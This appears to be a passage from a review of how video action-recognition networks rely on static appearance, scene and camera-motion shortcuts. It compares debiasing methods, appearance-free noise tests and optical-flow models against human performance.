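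Larger models don't necessarily depend less on still appearance. UniFormerV2, which builds on CLIP, reached 87.8 percent on the original Kinetics clips and 68.5 percent on SCUBA, but also 44.0 percent on SCUFO. Its contrasted accuracy was 27.0 percent, barely higher than the small transformer's. Li and colleagues attribute this to its pre-training on still images.

However, a high SCUFO score does not always indicate a shortcut. A network that recognises a frozen golfer's posture, which is a relevant cue, scores as just as biased as one that recognises the golfer's trousers.

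Objects can also serve as shortcuts. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that must name a verb and an object, including in combinations missing from the training data. Existing models often inferred the verb from the object. As training continued, they relied less on the video and more on which verbs and objects usually occur together.

### Debiasing methods as a check on the tests

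Several groups have tried to reduce static bias through training, and their methods also help show what the tests measure. ActorCutMix cuts out the people in training clips and puts them on other backgrounds. FAME does the same with the regions that move. Both should reduce scene bias, but neither separates the actor's movement from their appearance.

Li and colleagues used several methods to train the same small transformer on Kinetics-400. The table gives accuracies in percent, and higher is better in every column except SCUFO, where lower is better. ARAS contains real videos of Kinetics actions in unusual places.

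| Training method | Original clips | SCUBA | SCUFO | Added still figure | ARAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.0 | 41.7 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 60.2 |
| Choi and colleagues' penalties | 72.2 | 42.3 | 21.5 | 27.1 | 60.3 |
| ActorCutMix | 74.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 | 29.0 | 61.2 |
| FAME | 73.8 | 48.8 | 21.3 | 29.5 | 60.4 |
| StillMix | 73.9 | 44.1 | 5.5 | 30.8 | 62.5 |

ActorCutMix and FAME improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and FAME ranks first in the table on SCUBA alone. But both methods also made the network slightly better at recognising frozen actors, and Li and colleagues conclude that part of the methods' gain on SCUBA comes from relying more on the actor's still appearance. Adding a still figure to the striped clips lowered these networks' accuracy by 19 to 20 points, about as much as it did for the network with ordinary training.

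Some of the improvement on SCUBA may also come from familiarity with cut edges, because ActorCutMix and FAME train on pasted actors and SCUBA tests on pasted actors. On ARAS, which has no pasted actors, FAME gained only 0.2 points.

**StillMix**, Li and colleagues' own method, doesn't cut anything out. They first train an image network to predict actions from single frames, and collect frames on which it is very confident. They then blend such a frame into every frame of another training clip:

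new clip = λ · (original clip) + (1 − λ) · (still frame, repeated)

The new clip keeps the original label. If a frame of a golf course is blended over a clip of someone brushing their teeth, the label is still "brushing teeth". Across many such clips, the golf course appears with many different actions and stops being useful for predicting any of them. The same is true of a golfer's clothes, which also appear in the still frame.

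Keeping the original label on each blended clip is essential. When Li and colleagues instead mixed the two labels in proportion to λ, one network's contrasted accuracy on HMDB51 fell from 33.1 to 5.1 percent. Choosing the frames carefully mattered far less, since accuracy was still 31.2 percent with random frames.

StillMix reduced accuracy on the frozen clips in SCUFO by more than two thirds, but it improved recognition of real actions in unusual places, tested by ARAS, by only 2.3 points. The Kinetics results come from a single training run for each method, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

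**ALBAR**, introduced by Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025), in *ALBAR*, penalises the use of still frames directly. For each training clip, it makes a second clip by repeating one frame, and gives both to the same network. The loss that training minimises is

L = CE(moving clip) − a · CE(still clip) + b · Σ p log p + c · G

CE is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. The second term is subtracted, so the total loss falls when the network gets the still clip wrong. In the third term, p runs over the probabilities for the still clip, and the sum is lowest when they are all equal. G measures how much the network's output changes when the still clip changes slightly, and penalising G makes training more stable.

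The third term was necessary because the network could satisfy the second while still learning the static cues. Trained with only the first two terms, it used those cues to predict a wrong label with high confidence. Its SCUFO accuracy on HMDB51 was 0.00 percent. Guessing among 51 classes would give about 2 percent, so the network must have used information about the correct label to avoid it so consistently.

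Contrasted accuracy did not reveal this, because the network scored 42.3 percent, better than StillMix's 40.3 percent. The test with the added still figure did reveal it, because the network scored 32.8 percent, against 36.6 percent for ordinary training. A very low SCUFO score is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using static cues, especially if it trained on the same kind of frozen clip.

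With all four terms, ALBAR raised SCUBA accuracy on HMDB51 from 43.9 to 53.5 percent and accuracy with the added figure from 36.6 to 48.1 percent, while accuracy on the original clips fell by about a point. On Kinetics-400, contrasted accuracy rose from 25.8 to 44.7 percent, but SCUBA accuracy rose only from 43.0 to 44.8 percent, so nearly all of the gain in contrasted accuracy came from the model failing on more frozen clips rather than recognising more moving ones.

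### A shortcut inside the test

Fioresi and colleagues also found a flaw in the UCF101 version of SCUBA. Li and colleagues had cut out the actors with hand-drawn rectangles, so the cutouts included some of the original background. In a "skiing" clip, for instance, the skier appears in front of the stripes inside a rectangle of snow. A network that relies on snow could still classify the clip correctly, even though the test is meant to detect that reliance.

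Li and colleagues had already noticed that these clips contained some useful background, and suggested it as the reason why stronger use of StillMix lowered the scores on UCF101 but not on the other datasets. Fioresi and colleagues replaced the boxes with outlines that follow the actor's body, and checked every clip by hand. The table gives average SCUBA accuracy on both versions, in percent:

| Training method | Boxes | Outlines |
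|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.3 | 18.8 |
| StillMix | 58.2 | 24.7 |
| ALBAR | 48.0 | 26.3 |

The scores fell by about half. Of the two debiasing methods, StillMix led by ten points with boxes, but ALBAR led by almost two with outlines. Fioresi and colleagues think ALBAR, their method, did worse on the box version because it made little use of the leaked background.

The drop may overstate the leak, though, because a box around a golfer also contains the club and ball, which are relevant to the action and which a tight outline may cut away. People could confirm 96 percent of the UCF101 clips in the version with boxes, but that doesn't show how recognisable the actions are with outlines.

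### When the scene is useful evidence

Ignoring the background, which all of these tests treat as a distraction, can reduce accuracy on ordinary footage. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on a 50-class subset of Kinetics, once with normal clips and once with only the segmented people. Training on the segmented people lowered accuracy on normal clips from 49.9 to 23.5 percent. It also raised swap human accuracy from 9.6 to 23.3 percent and lowered swap background error from 23.4 to 2.1 percent, which is about chance.

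Other versions had two branches, one for the full clip and one for the segmented person. The version with the lowest background error reached 52.0 percent accuracy on normal clips, better than Slow-Only, while its human accuracy on swapped clips rose to 12.8 percent and its background error fell to 19.6 percent. This network used the person somewhat more while still using the scene, but its predictions on swapped clips still matched the background more often than the actor.

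The drawbacks of reducing static bias vary between datasets. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) trained two streams side by side. The first gets normal clips, and the second gets only static information, for example from clips with shuffled or repeated frames. One penalty pushes the two streams' features to be statistically independent. Another, similar to the one Choi and colleagues used, discourages the first stream from encoding the scene. Only the first stream makes the final prediction.

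One version of this method raised swap human accuracy on UCF101 from 19.6 to 25.5 percent and lowered background error from 32.7 to 27.5 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal clips. On Temporal-32, it raised swap human accuracy from 9.6 to 14.6 percent and lowered background error from 36.3 to 29.4 percent, but accuracy on normal clips fell from 80.9 to 73.9 percent.

Temporal-32 consists of 32 Kinetics classes that people find hard to recognise when the frames are out of order. Yet before debiasing, the network kept 77 percent of its accuracy after the toolkit had painted the people out. A network can evidently use backgrounds to recognise even classes for which human viewers need movement.

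Whether a loss of seven points is worth it depends on how often the actor and the scene conflict. A swap test pairs them at random, so they conflict much more often than in normal footage.

### Which of the tested models had a motion stream

Several of these models have two streams, but none is known to take optical flow. All the networks in Li and colleagues' tests take RGB frames, including both streams of SlowFast. So do ALBAR, both streams in Kobayashi and colleagues' method, and all the models that Zhou and colleagues compared. Chung and colleagues describe no flow input for any of their 14 designs. The results therefore show that networks often rely on static cues even when they have access to movement, but they don't show whether a separate motion stream would change that.

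Running the same tests on a flow-based model would require care. The toolkit pastes actors onto moving video, so the flow would include the camera motion of clip B. In SCUBA the background is still, but if the original camera followed the golfer or panned past him, its motion would still affect how his figure moves across the new picture. In SCUFO nothing moves, so the flow is zero everywhere and a motion stream would have chance accuracy. That counts as an excellent score on this test, even if the stream had learned only camera pans.

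## Tests that leave only motion, and what optical flow still shows

Frozen clips contain no motion, so testing a motion stream requires the opposite edit, which removes appearance and keeps the movement. Optical flow does not fully remove appearance, because it keeps the outline of whatever moves, such as a golfer's arms and club.

Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, measured how much a classifier can learn from a single flow field. They trained ResNet50, an image network, to recognize UCF101 actions from a single image. It reached 65.6 percent accuracy with ordinary frames and 29.4 percent with flow fields. With single frames from **appearance-free videos**, which show moving noise, it reached 1.1 percent, about what random guessing among 101 classes would give.

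The 29.4 percent doesn't come from outlines alone. A flow field compares two frames, so the network could also use the direction in which an arm or leg is moving at that moment. But outlines clearly help, and Ilic and colleagues note that people can recognise violin playing and knitting in pictures of the flow.

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because the answer in its test is itself a shape. The researchers hid words and objects in noise that moves one way inside the shape and the other way outside it. Each frame looks random, but the shape appears when the video plays. Six people identified about 98 percent of the hidden items, while every video language model tested scored zero. The researchers then computed optical flow and drew the boundaries between differently moving regions onto the frames. This raised accuracy to 51.5 percent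 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 59.1 percent for GPT-4o, so the flow must have contained readable shapes. The boundaries hardly helped in scenes with complex movement, where they were fragmented. The zeros apply to models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, and newer ones may do better.

### Flow in the wrong order

If outlines account for much of what a motion stream uses, it should still work when the movement is wrong. Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017), in *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, tested this on a two-stream model whose motion stream takes blocks of five flow fields, computed from six consecutive frames. Without retraining the model, they altered the UCF101 test videos in several ways. Accuracies are in percent:

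| Change to the test videos | Motion stream | Appearance stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.85 | 85.43 |
| Flow fields shuffled within each block | 78.64 | not applicable |
| Frames shuffled before computing flow | 59.55 | not applicable |
| Brightness of each colour channel rescaled | 85.71 | 62.65 |
| Colours replaced at random | 84.30 | 34.23 |

Shuffling the frames doesn't affect the appearance stream, which takes one frame at a time. Optical flow computed from shuffled frames no longer follows the real movement, but it still shows the shapes of whatever moved. The motion stream kept more than two thirds of its accuracy with this flow as input.

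Sevilla-Lara and colleagues conclude that flow helps mainly because it varies less with appearance than RGB does. If an actor wears red in a training clip and blue in a test clip, the RGB frames differ but the flow is nearly the same, so the network has less variation to learn. They suggest that this may also be why flow loses its lead over RGB on very large datasets. A network trained on RGB clips with many different clothes and backgrounds can learn to ignore those differences without flow. For Kinetics-400, Carreira and Zisserman suspected a different cause, camera motion.

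The shuffling result is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on shape than it seems, because only six neighbouring frames are reordered. Flow from the first frame to the fourth still shows an arm moving vertically, and a reversed pair shows the same movement in the opposite direction. The classifier therefore still had some information about movement when it reached 59.55 percent accuracy.

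The colour results are clearer, and they indicate that a motion stream can't use shortcuts such as the green of a fairway or the colour of a golfer's trousers. It could still recognise a guitar or a horse by its outline, as long as the object moves differently from the background, so foreground static bias is possible there too. Optical flow also retains camera movement.

### Making a video out of noise

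To remove the outlines from single frames as well, Ilic and colleagues transferred the movement of each UCF101 video to random noise:

1. The program fills one frame with randomly coloured pixels.
2. RAFT, a neural network that estimates optical flow, computes the flow between each pair of consecutive frames in the original video.
3. The program moves the noise pixels along that flow to make each new frame.

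If the golfer's hand moves four pixels to the right, the noise there moves with it by the same amount. Moving pixels overwrite the ones they cover, and noise from the initial frame fills the gaps they leave behind. Each pixel keeps its exact colour. Alternatives such as blending neighbouring pixels left artifacts, which in the worst cases revealed the actor's outline in single frames.

The resulting dataset, AFD101, has an appearance-free version of every UCF101 video. ResNet50's 1.1 percent accuracy is good evidence that single frames contain nothing useful, at least for that kind of network. But outlines reappear as soon as a viewer or a network compares frames. The noise on a galloping horse moves together, so the horse's shape stands out. A model that scores high on AFD101 may therefore still be recognizing objects by their shape.

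### Networks that train on noise

Ilic and colleagues trained and tested each network on ordinary UCF101 videos, then did the same with AFD101. Most networks started from weights trained on photographs, with no earlier training on video, so their scores on ordinary videos are below the best published ones. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Input | UCF101 | AFD101 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
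| Two-stream design of 2014 | RGB and flow | 76.1 | 29.3 | 46.8 |
| I3D | RGB | 67.8 | 43.3 | 24.5 |
| I3D | Flow | 54.5 | 44.4 | 10.1 |
| SlowFast | RGB | 82.9 | 55.4 | 27.5 |
| Fast stream of SlowFast | RGB | 50.5 | 45.9 | 4.6 |
| MViT, a video transformer | RGB | 82.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 |
| X3D-M, a 3D network | RGB | 81.5 | 58.2 | 23.3 |
| E2S-X3D | RGB and flow | 85.7 | 73.9 | 11.8 |

The original two-stream design had the largest drop of all the video models, even though it has a motion stream. Its appearance stream takes a single frame, which on AFD101 is pure noise, so the remaining 29.3 percent accuracy must come from the motion stream. Mixing in the appearance stream's chance-level scores may have made the result worse. Using flow as input can't be the whole problem, since I3D did much better on AFD101 with flow alone.

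A small drop in accuracy is not always a good sign. The Fast stream lost less than five points, but it classified only about half of the ordinary videos correctly. X3D-M lost far more and still did better on noise, at 58.2 percent. This result also shows that a network without a flow input can learn to extract movement from pixels when it has nothing else to learn from.

E2S-X3D, Ilic and colleagues' own model, adds a flow network to X3D-M. The RGB stream takes 16 frames, a smaller X3D network takes flow from RAFT, and a final layer classifies their joined features. On AFD101 it beat every other model by at least 15 points.

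To test whether the improvement came simply from having two networks, the researchers also trained a version that received RGB in both streams. Its accuracy was 10.6 points lower on UCF101, at about 75.1 percent, and 30.7 points lower on AFD101, at about 43.2 percent. They conclude that explicit flow is crucial, but this comparison probably exaggerates its benefit. The control scored well below X3D-M alone, and a second RGB stream shouldn't reduce accuracy that much, so the control may not have trained well. Compared with X3D-M alone, E2S-X3D gained 4.2 points on UCF101 and 15.7 on AFD101.

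### How people compare

To compare networks with people, Ilic and colleagues needed a shorter list of labels, so they chose five UCF101 classes that ResNet50 often confused when it had only a single frame: lunges, push-ups, pull-ups, jumping jacks and playing on a swing. The ordinary clips of these classes make up UCF5, and the noise versions make up AFD5.

Ten volunteers watched 20 labelled examples of each kind of video before being tested on 90 clips of that kind. They were right on 98.9 percent of the ordinary clips and 89.8 percent of the noise clips. The noise clips they most often got wrong typically had sudden, fast camera movement. They also took longer to recognise most actions in noise, with jumping jacks as the exception.

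On AFD5, X3D-M scored 71.5 percent and MViT scored 22.2 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. E2S-X3D scored 90.8 percent, about the same as the volunteers, but it had trained on thousands of noise videos, while the volunteers had seen 20.

### People and networks without practice

Kumar and Giese (2026) removed that training in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*. They showed 22 participants four labelled ordinary clips of each of the five actions, then tested them without feedback on 75 ordinary clips and on two kinds of appearance-free clip.

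In one kind of clip, AFD5, the background noise stays still when the camera doesn't move, which makes the moving body easy to pick out. Kumar and Giese therefore made a second set, AFF5, from 500 sparse dots on a black background. The dots follow the flow of the original video, but each lasts only eight frames before a new one appears in a random place. This flicker disrupts the still background, while the dots on the actor keep moving with the body.

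The participants were right on 98.9 percent of the ordinary clips, 84.0 percent of the AFD5 clips and 78.7 percent of the AFF5 clips. Half saw AFD5 first and half saw AFF5 first, and the gap between the two sets was about the same in both groups. The 84.0 percent isn't directly comparable with the 89.8 percent in the earlier experiment, because Kumar and Giese selected their clips to avoid very easy and very hard ones. The participants had also already seen the ordinary version of every noise clip, and may have become used to the noise during the test.

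Kumar and Giese then built CG2-X3D, which combines an RGB stream and a flow stream much as E2S-X3D does, but uses an older algorithm (Farnebäck's) to compute the flow. It also has a **coherence gate**, which weakens the flow wherever neighbouring pixels move in different directions. For each pixel x, the gate first computes

c(x) = ‖ (1/81) · Σ n(y) ‖

The sum runs over the 81 pixels y in a 9 × 9 square around x, and n(y) is the flow at y, rescaled to length 1 so that only its direction counts. If all 81 vectors point right, c is 1. If 60 point right and 21 point left, c is (60 − 21)/81, or about 0.48. If they point in random directions, they nearly cancel out and c is close to 0.

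The gate then turns c into a weight w, which is 0 up to c = 0.3 and rises evenly to 1 at c = 1. For c = 0.48, w is about 0.26. The remaining steps are

new gate = r · w^β

g_t = 0.8 · g_(t−1) + 0.2 · (new gate)

Here r is the pixel's speed relative to the fast movements in the frame, with very slow movements set to zero. β controls how strongly the gate suppresses partly coherent motion. The model multiplies the speed at each pixel by g_t before passing the flow to the motion network. Because g_t depends mostly on earlier frames, a brief flicker has little effect, while a steadily moving arm gets through. A steady camera pan also gets through because its flow arrows all point the same way.

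All the networks had earlier training on Kinetics. Kumar and Giese then trained them on 409 ordinary UCF5 clips, with no appearance-free clips at all, and tested them on 174 others in all three versions. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, in percent:

| Model | UCF5 | AFD5 | AFF5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG2-X3D, both streams | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| CG2-X3D, RGB stream only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
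| CG2-X3D, flow stream only | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| CG2-X3D without the gate | 96.4 | 60.7 | 33.5 |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| I3D | 94.7 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| SlowFast | 90.9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| MViTv2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| TimeSformer, a video transformer | 93.9 | 24.0 | 20.5 |
| Human participants | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The RGB stream was excellent on ordinary clips but barely better than guessing on the noise clips of AFD5. The flow stream was much weaker on ordinary clips but lost only 9.3 points on AFD5. The full network, which uses both streams, did about as well as the RGB stream on ordinary clips and about as well as the flow stream on AFD5. The flow stream scored slightly lower than the full network on AFD5, but its results varied considerably between training runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

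A flow input was not enough by itself. E2S-X3D matched people after training on noise, but without that training it was more than 30 points behind them. The gate made a large difference on AFF5, where flickering dots disturb the flow, and a smaller one on AFD5.

### What a failure on noise means

The RGB stream of CG2-X3D is an X3D-M network that takes 16 frames, so it had access to movement. The same design reached 71.5 percent on AFD5 when Ilic and colleagues trained it on noise. It can therefore learn to recognise these actions from movement alone, but it did not learn to do so from ordinary videos.

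A network can fail on noise without relying on a spurious cue. It could recognise push-ups by the straight, horizontal body, which is part of what the label names, and fail because no single frame of noise shows a body. It might also find the arms by their appearance and then follow how they move, which is sensible in ordinary clips but impossible when no arms are visible. Noise is also so unlike ordinary video that it may disrupt a network's early layers before the network can use the movement.

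Success on noise doesn't show that a network avoids shortcuts either. CG2-X3D still has an RGB stream, which would receive the golf course in an ordinary golf video. Researchers would have to test the network on clips where actor and scene conflict, as in the swap tests, to find out which one it follows.

The choice of five classes further limits the results. Ilic and colleagues picked actions that look alike in still frames and depend more on body movement than on objects, which favors a motion stream. Kumar and Giese acknowledge that the pattern may not hold with more classes, and their experiment doesn't show, for example, how well the flow stream would tell wind instruments apart.

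Other experiments have found similar failures with different actions and kinds of video. Han, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, trained networks on ordinary videos and tested them on point-light displays, which show only white dots at a person's joints. With six dots and the ten actions in the NW-UCLA dataset, six standard video networks scored between 8.7 and 16.6 percent, where guessing would give 10. The paper's own model scored 42.8 percent. Its only input is flow, computed by matching features from an image network instead of raw pixels. The standard networks still did worse than this model when trained on ordinary pixel-level flow, so the type of flow, or how a network processes it, also matters. Point-light displays are a less strict test than noise because the positions of the dots show some of the posture in every frame.

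The problem also appears in the much simpler task of detecting which way an object is moving. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) trained decoders to read this direction from the internal features of video networks. The decoders worked on ordinary videos but fell to chance on appearance-free ones. Decoders trained in the same way on recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, still worked on the appearance-free videos. The networks' features evidently contained information about movement, but in a form that depended on what the moving object looked like.

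### Dependence on the flow estimator

A motion stream can also fail because the flow it receives is wrong. Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, tested 40 neural flow estimators on sparse dots with the same number and lifetime as those in AFF5. For each estimator, they trained a second network to mark the moving object in ordinary-looking rendered videos, then tested it on dots that moved in the same way. They scored the overlap between the marked region and the true one from 0 to 1. The version of RAFT that did best on the rendered videos scored 0.886 on them and 0.132 on the dots.

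A motion-energy model from 1998, based on recordings from the brain, did better. It applies filters that respond to particular directions and speeds over several frames, instead of matching features between two frames. Its score fell only from 0.759 to 0.600, and it was the only model to match people at identifying shapes in moving dots.

The model was less successful at recognising actions. When Kumar and Giese used it in place of their flow and gate, accuracy was 66.8 percent on AFD5 but only 24.5 percent on AFF5. Tangemann and colleagues had used exact flow from computer-generated scenes with one moving object, whereas AFF5 uses flow estimated from real videos. Locating an object is also easier than identifying its action.

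The choice of estimator matters on ordinary videos too. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found that the same recognition model, fine-tuned for each estimator, scored 56.9 percent on UCF101 with flow from FlowNet and 80.9 percent with flow from SpyNet. Average error on standard flow benchmarks poorly predicted which estimator would work best. Accuracy near the edges of moving objects predicted it better, which is further evidence that recognition depends on outlines. The study compared only six estimators, so these correlations are rough.

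AFD5 and AFF5 also depend on RAFT, which produced the movement in both. If RAFT misses the movement of a hand, the noise doesn't move there, and no person or network can recover it. The networks in Ilic and colleagues' study that take flow also use RAFT to estimate flow in the noise videos, which might give them an advantage over a network with a different estimator. CG2-X3D avoids this overlap by using Farnebäck's algorithm. The participants' 84.0 percent accuracy on AFD5 suggests that RAFT preserved enough movement to recognise these five actions, but nobody has tested people on the other 96 classes in AFD101.

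## Camera motion as a spurious cue

Optical flow includes camera motion even though it contains no colour, and this motion often depends on what the person holding the camera is filming.

### How filming habits create the cue

Suppose a runner moves five pixels per frame in a picture 320 pixels wide, the usual width of UCF101 clips. If the camera stays still, the runner crosses the picture in 64 frames, or about two and a half seconds at 25 frames per second. Anyone who wants a longer shot has to turn the camera to follow the runner, but someone filming a guitarist has no reason to do that.

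In a collection of clips where the camera follows the runner, a steady pan is a cue for "running". A network that relied on this cue would miss a runner on a treadmill filmed from a tripod, and it might predict "running" when a camera follows a passing bus.

Moving cameras are common in the older datasets. *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011), which introduced HMDB51, reports camera motion in 59.9 percent of the dataset's clips. *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (Wei, Lim and colleagues, 2018) reports significant camera motion in 73 percent of UCF101. Camera motion is a useful cue only if it differs between classes, which neither figure shows. Kuehne and colleagues suspected, however, that amateurs on YouTube prefer certain vantage points and camera positions.

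Ordinary testing would not expose a network that relies on camera motion to recognize actions. For each action in HMDB51, the training and test sets have the same proportion of clips with a moving camera. This balancing avoids accidental differences between the sets, but it makes any link between camera motion and the action equally strong in both.

Camera motion can also be relevant to the label, especially in first-person video. Xue, Grauman and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing without Pixels*, trained a network that receives only the path of a head-mounted camera. In a test with eight activities, the network recognised basketball and bouldering with over 90 percent accuracy. The camera's path is part of the action in these videos because the camera moves with the player or climber.

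### The flow that a moving camera produces

Take a motionless point at distance Z in front of the camera. It appears at position (x, y) in the picture, in pixels from the centre, with x to the right and y downwards. The focal length f, also in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Between two frames, the camera moves by T_x to the right, T_y downwards and T_z forwards, and turns by small angles ω_x, ω_y and ω_z (in radians) around the same three axes. The point's flow (u, v) is then approximately

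u = (x·T_z − f·T_x) / Z + (xy/f)·ω_x − (f + x²/f)·ω_y + y·ω_z

v = (y·T_z − f·T_y) / Z + (f + y²/f)·ω_x − (xy/f)·ω_y − x·ω_z

The distance Z divides only the terms for the camera's change of position. Turning the camera therefore shifts near and far points in the image by the same amount, while changing its position shifts near points more.

With a focal length of f = 500 pixels, turning the camera right by 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) moves an object at the centre of the picture five pixels to the left, whether it is a nearby bush or a distant hill. If the camera slides five centimetres to the right without turning, a bush five metres away moves 500 × 0.05 / 5 = 5 pixels, but a tree fifty metres away moves only half a pixel.

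A moving camera therefore adds information about the scene's layout to the motion stream. On a fairway, the flow decreases smoothly from the grass in front of the camera to the horizon, while in a kitchen it changes abruptly at the edges of tables and cupboards. A motion stream could use such patterns to recognise the place, so it could have scene bias even if it receives no colour. The equation shows that this information is available, but it doesn't show that networks use it.

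### A tracking shot

Suppose the camera pans to keep a runner centered in the picture. The background moves at −5 pixels a frame, the runner's body stays at 0 (ignoring his arms and legs), and he fills a fifth of the picture. The mean flow is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4. Subtracting it leaves −1 for the background and +4 for the runner. Subtracting the background's flow instead leaves 0 for the background and +5 for the runner.

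The table compares this shot with two others. Each cell gives the background first and the runner second, in pixels per frame.

| Shot | Original flow | Minus the mean | Minus the background's flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera follows, runner fills a fifth | −5, 0 | −1, +4 | 0, +5 |
| Camera still, runner fills a fifth | 0, +5 | −1, +4 | 0, +5 |
| Camera follows, runner fills half | −5, 0 | −2.5, +2.5 | 0, +5 |

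Subtracting the mean flow makes the first two shots identical, but it also makes a motionless background appear to move by an amount that depends on how much of the picture the runner fills. Subtracting the background's flow avoids this error but requires knowing which pixels belong to the background.

In the original flow of the tracking shot, only the background shows how fast the runner is going. A network that responds to the background flow of −5 may have learned how runners are usually filmed, or it may be using the runner's real speed. The coherence gate in CG2-X3D would not separate these two possibilities, because it lets steady movement in one direction through.

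Some information about camera motion also remains after either subtraction. For example, in a stack of ten flow fields, a runner filmed by a still camera is 45 pixels further right in the last field than in the first. If the camera follows him, he stays in the middle of the frame. A network can use this difference in position even when the flow values are identical.

### What removing camera motion did to accuracy

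In the 2014 two-stream network, subtracting the mean flow raised the motion stream's accuracy on UCF101 by 1.1 points. Part of this gain may be unrelated to camera motion, because networks generally benefit from inputs centred on zero, as Simonyan and Zisserman note. The network could also cancel some camera motion without mean subtraction. Some of its first-layer filters had learned to compute differences between neighbouring flow vectors, and these differences are zero in a uniform pan.

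Wang and Schmid's improved trajectories (2013) corrected for camera motion more precisely. The method follows points through the video and describes the movement around them, without using a neural network. It matches points between consecutive frames, leaving out areas where a detector has found people, and uses the matches to estimate how the camera changed the picture. Subtracting that change from the flow made the descriptions of movement more useful for recognising actions.

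Temporal Segment Networks, a 2016 two-stream design that samples short pieces from the whole clip, adopted this correction under the name **warped flow**. The motion stream was slightly less accurate on UCF101 with warped flow alone than with ordinary flow. *The benefits of synthetic data for action categorization* (Ballout, Tuqan and colleagues, 2020) gives 87.2 percent for ordinary flow.

Both corrections estimate a homography, a transformation that maps one view of a flat surface onto another. It can undo any turn of the camera, because depth doesn't affect the flow from turning. However, when the camera travels, a homography is exact only if the background is flat. In the sliding-camera example, it could cancel the movement of the distant tree or the bush, but not both if other points lie at many depths. Warped flow therefore still contains some information about the scene's layout.

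These results don't show whether the networks had relied on camera motion. Removing it takes away noise, which should raise accuracy, but may also take away a cue that predicts the label, such as a pan, which should lower accuracy on ordinary test clips. Suppose removing the noise raises accuracy by 4 percentage points and removing the cue lowers it by 3. Accuracy then rises by one point, even though the network had relied on the cue. A small loss, as with warped flow, could mean that the shortcut mattered slightly more than the noise, but it could also come from errors in estimating the homography. Camera motion could also make actions harder to recognise in some classes while predicting the label in others.

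Another approach is to keep camera motion but make it useless for predicting the label. Ballout and colleagues rendered animated figures performing actions from HMDB51 and UCF101, with a virtual camera that shook at random or tracked the action. They trained an additional stream for a Temporal Segment Network on flow from both these videos and real ones. Accuracy on HMDB51 rose from 68.5 to 71.8 percent with 4,000 synthetic videos and to 72.4 percent with 8,000. But the synthetic videos also added examples of each action, from several viewpoints, so the improvement can't be credited to the random camera movement.

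### Four direct tests

Testing for reliance requires changing the camera's movement while leaving the action alone, or isolating the camera's movement completely. Hiding some of the frames would not be enough, because it removes the camera's movement and the actor's together. Four tests would be more direct:

1. Train a classifier on nothing but the camera's path and measure how often it predicts the right action.
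2. Stabilise the test clips and see how a model trained on ordinary clips labels them.
3. Add an artificial pan to clips from a still camera and see whether predictions shift towards actions that people usually film with a pan.
4. Exchange camera paths between classes, so that a guitarist appears with the pan typical of a runner, and count how often the prediction follows the camera.

No study found so far has run any of these tests on a two-stream action classifier, and none has tested any other kind of action classifier by exchanging camera paths. Related experiments exist for the other three tests.

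#### The camera's path alone

Xue and colleagues tested whether camera motion alone could predict the class of UCF101 clips. They estimated the camera's position and direction five times per second and gave a small transformer only those estimates. The transformer had been pretrained on about 88,000 clips to match camera paths with written descriptions of the videos. It chose the correct label from 101 classes for 17.9 to 19.6 percent of clips, depending on which of three programs estimated the path, compared with about 1 percent for random guessing.

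In the *RESOUND* formula, 19.6 percent corresponds to a representation bias of about 2.99 towards camera paths, compared with 4.33 towards objects. The camera's path predicts the label on UCF101, but much less well than the objects in view. As with the other biases, the measured value might be higher with a better classifier.

The researchers also picked eight classes with strong camera movement, including skateboarding, walking a dog and soccer penalties. Accuracy on these classes was between 64 and 69 percent. This shows how strong the cue can be in favourable cases, not in a typical class.

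The estimated camera paths may also include some of the motion of the action itself. Xue and colleagues found cases in which an estimator mistook a moving object for camera motion. If an estimated path includes some of a runner's movement, for example, the classifier isn't using camera motion alone.

Even so, the result affects how to interpret the tests on appearance-free videos, which reproduce the whole flow, including the flow caused by the camera. A network may therefore have labelled some AFD101 clips correctly from the camera's movement. Kumar and Giese also caution that much of the evidence on recognising degraded body movement comes from simplified stimuli, and that researchers still need to investigate how well it applies to videos with camera motion.

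#### Stabilised clips

The closest experiment to the stabilisation test is by Wei and colleagues, who trained a network that takes only optical flow to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. To see what it had learned, they took the UCF101 clips about which it was most confident and grouped them by the network's internal features. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in.

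On clips that a program could stabilise well, the network's accuracy was 88 percent before stabilisation and 75 percent after, where guessing would give 50. The network had evidently learned a filming habit, perhaps that people zoom in more often than out. This is good evidence that a motion stream can learn such habits as shortcuts when they predict the label. It doesn't show how much motion streams use them to classify actions, which offer many other cues.

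Stabilisation can introduce another spurious cue, because aligning the frames leaves empty borders that shift as the camera moves. This network had already relied on borders in UCF101, where many clips have black bars that are not perfectly black after compression. Blanking the bars completely reduced accuracy from 98 to 90 percent.

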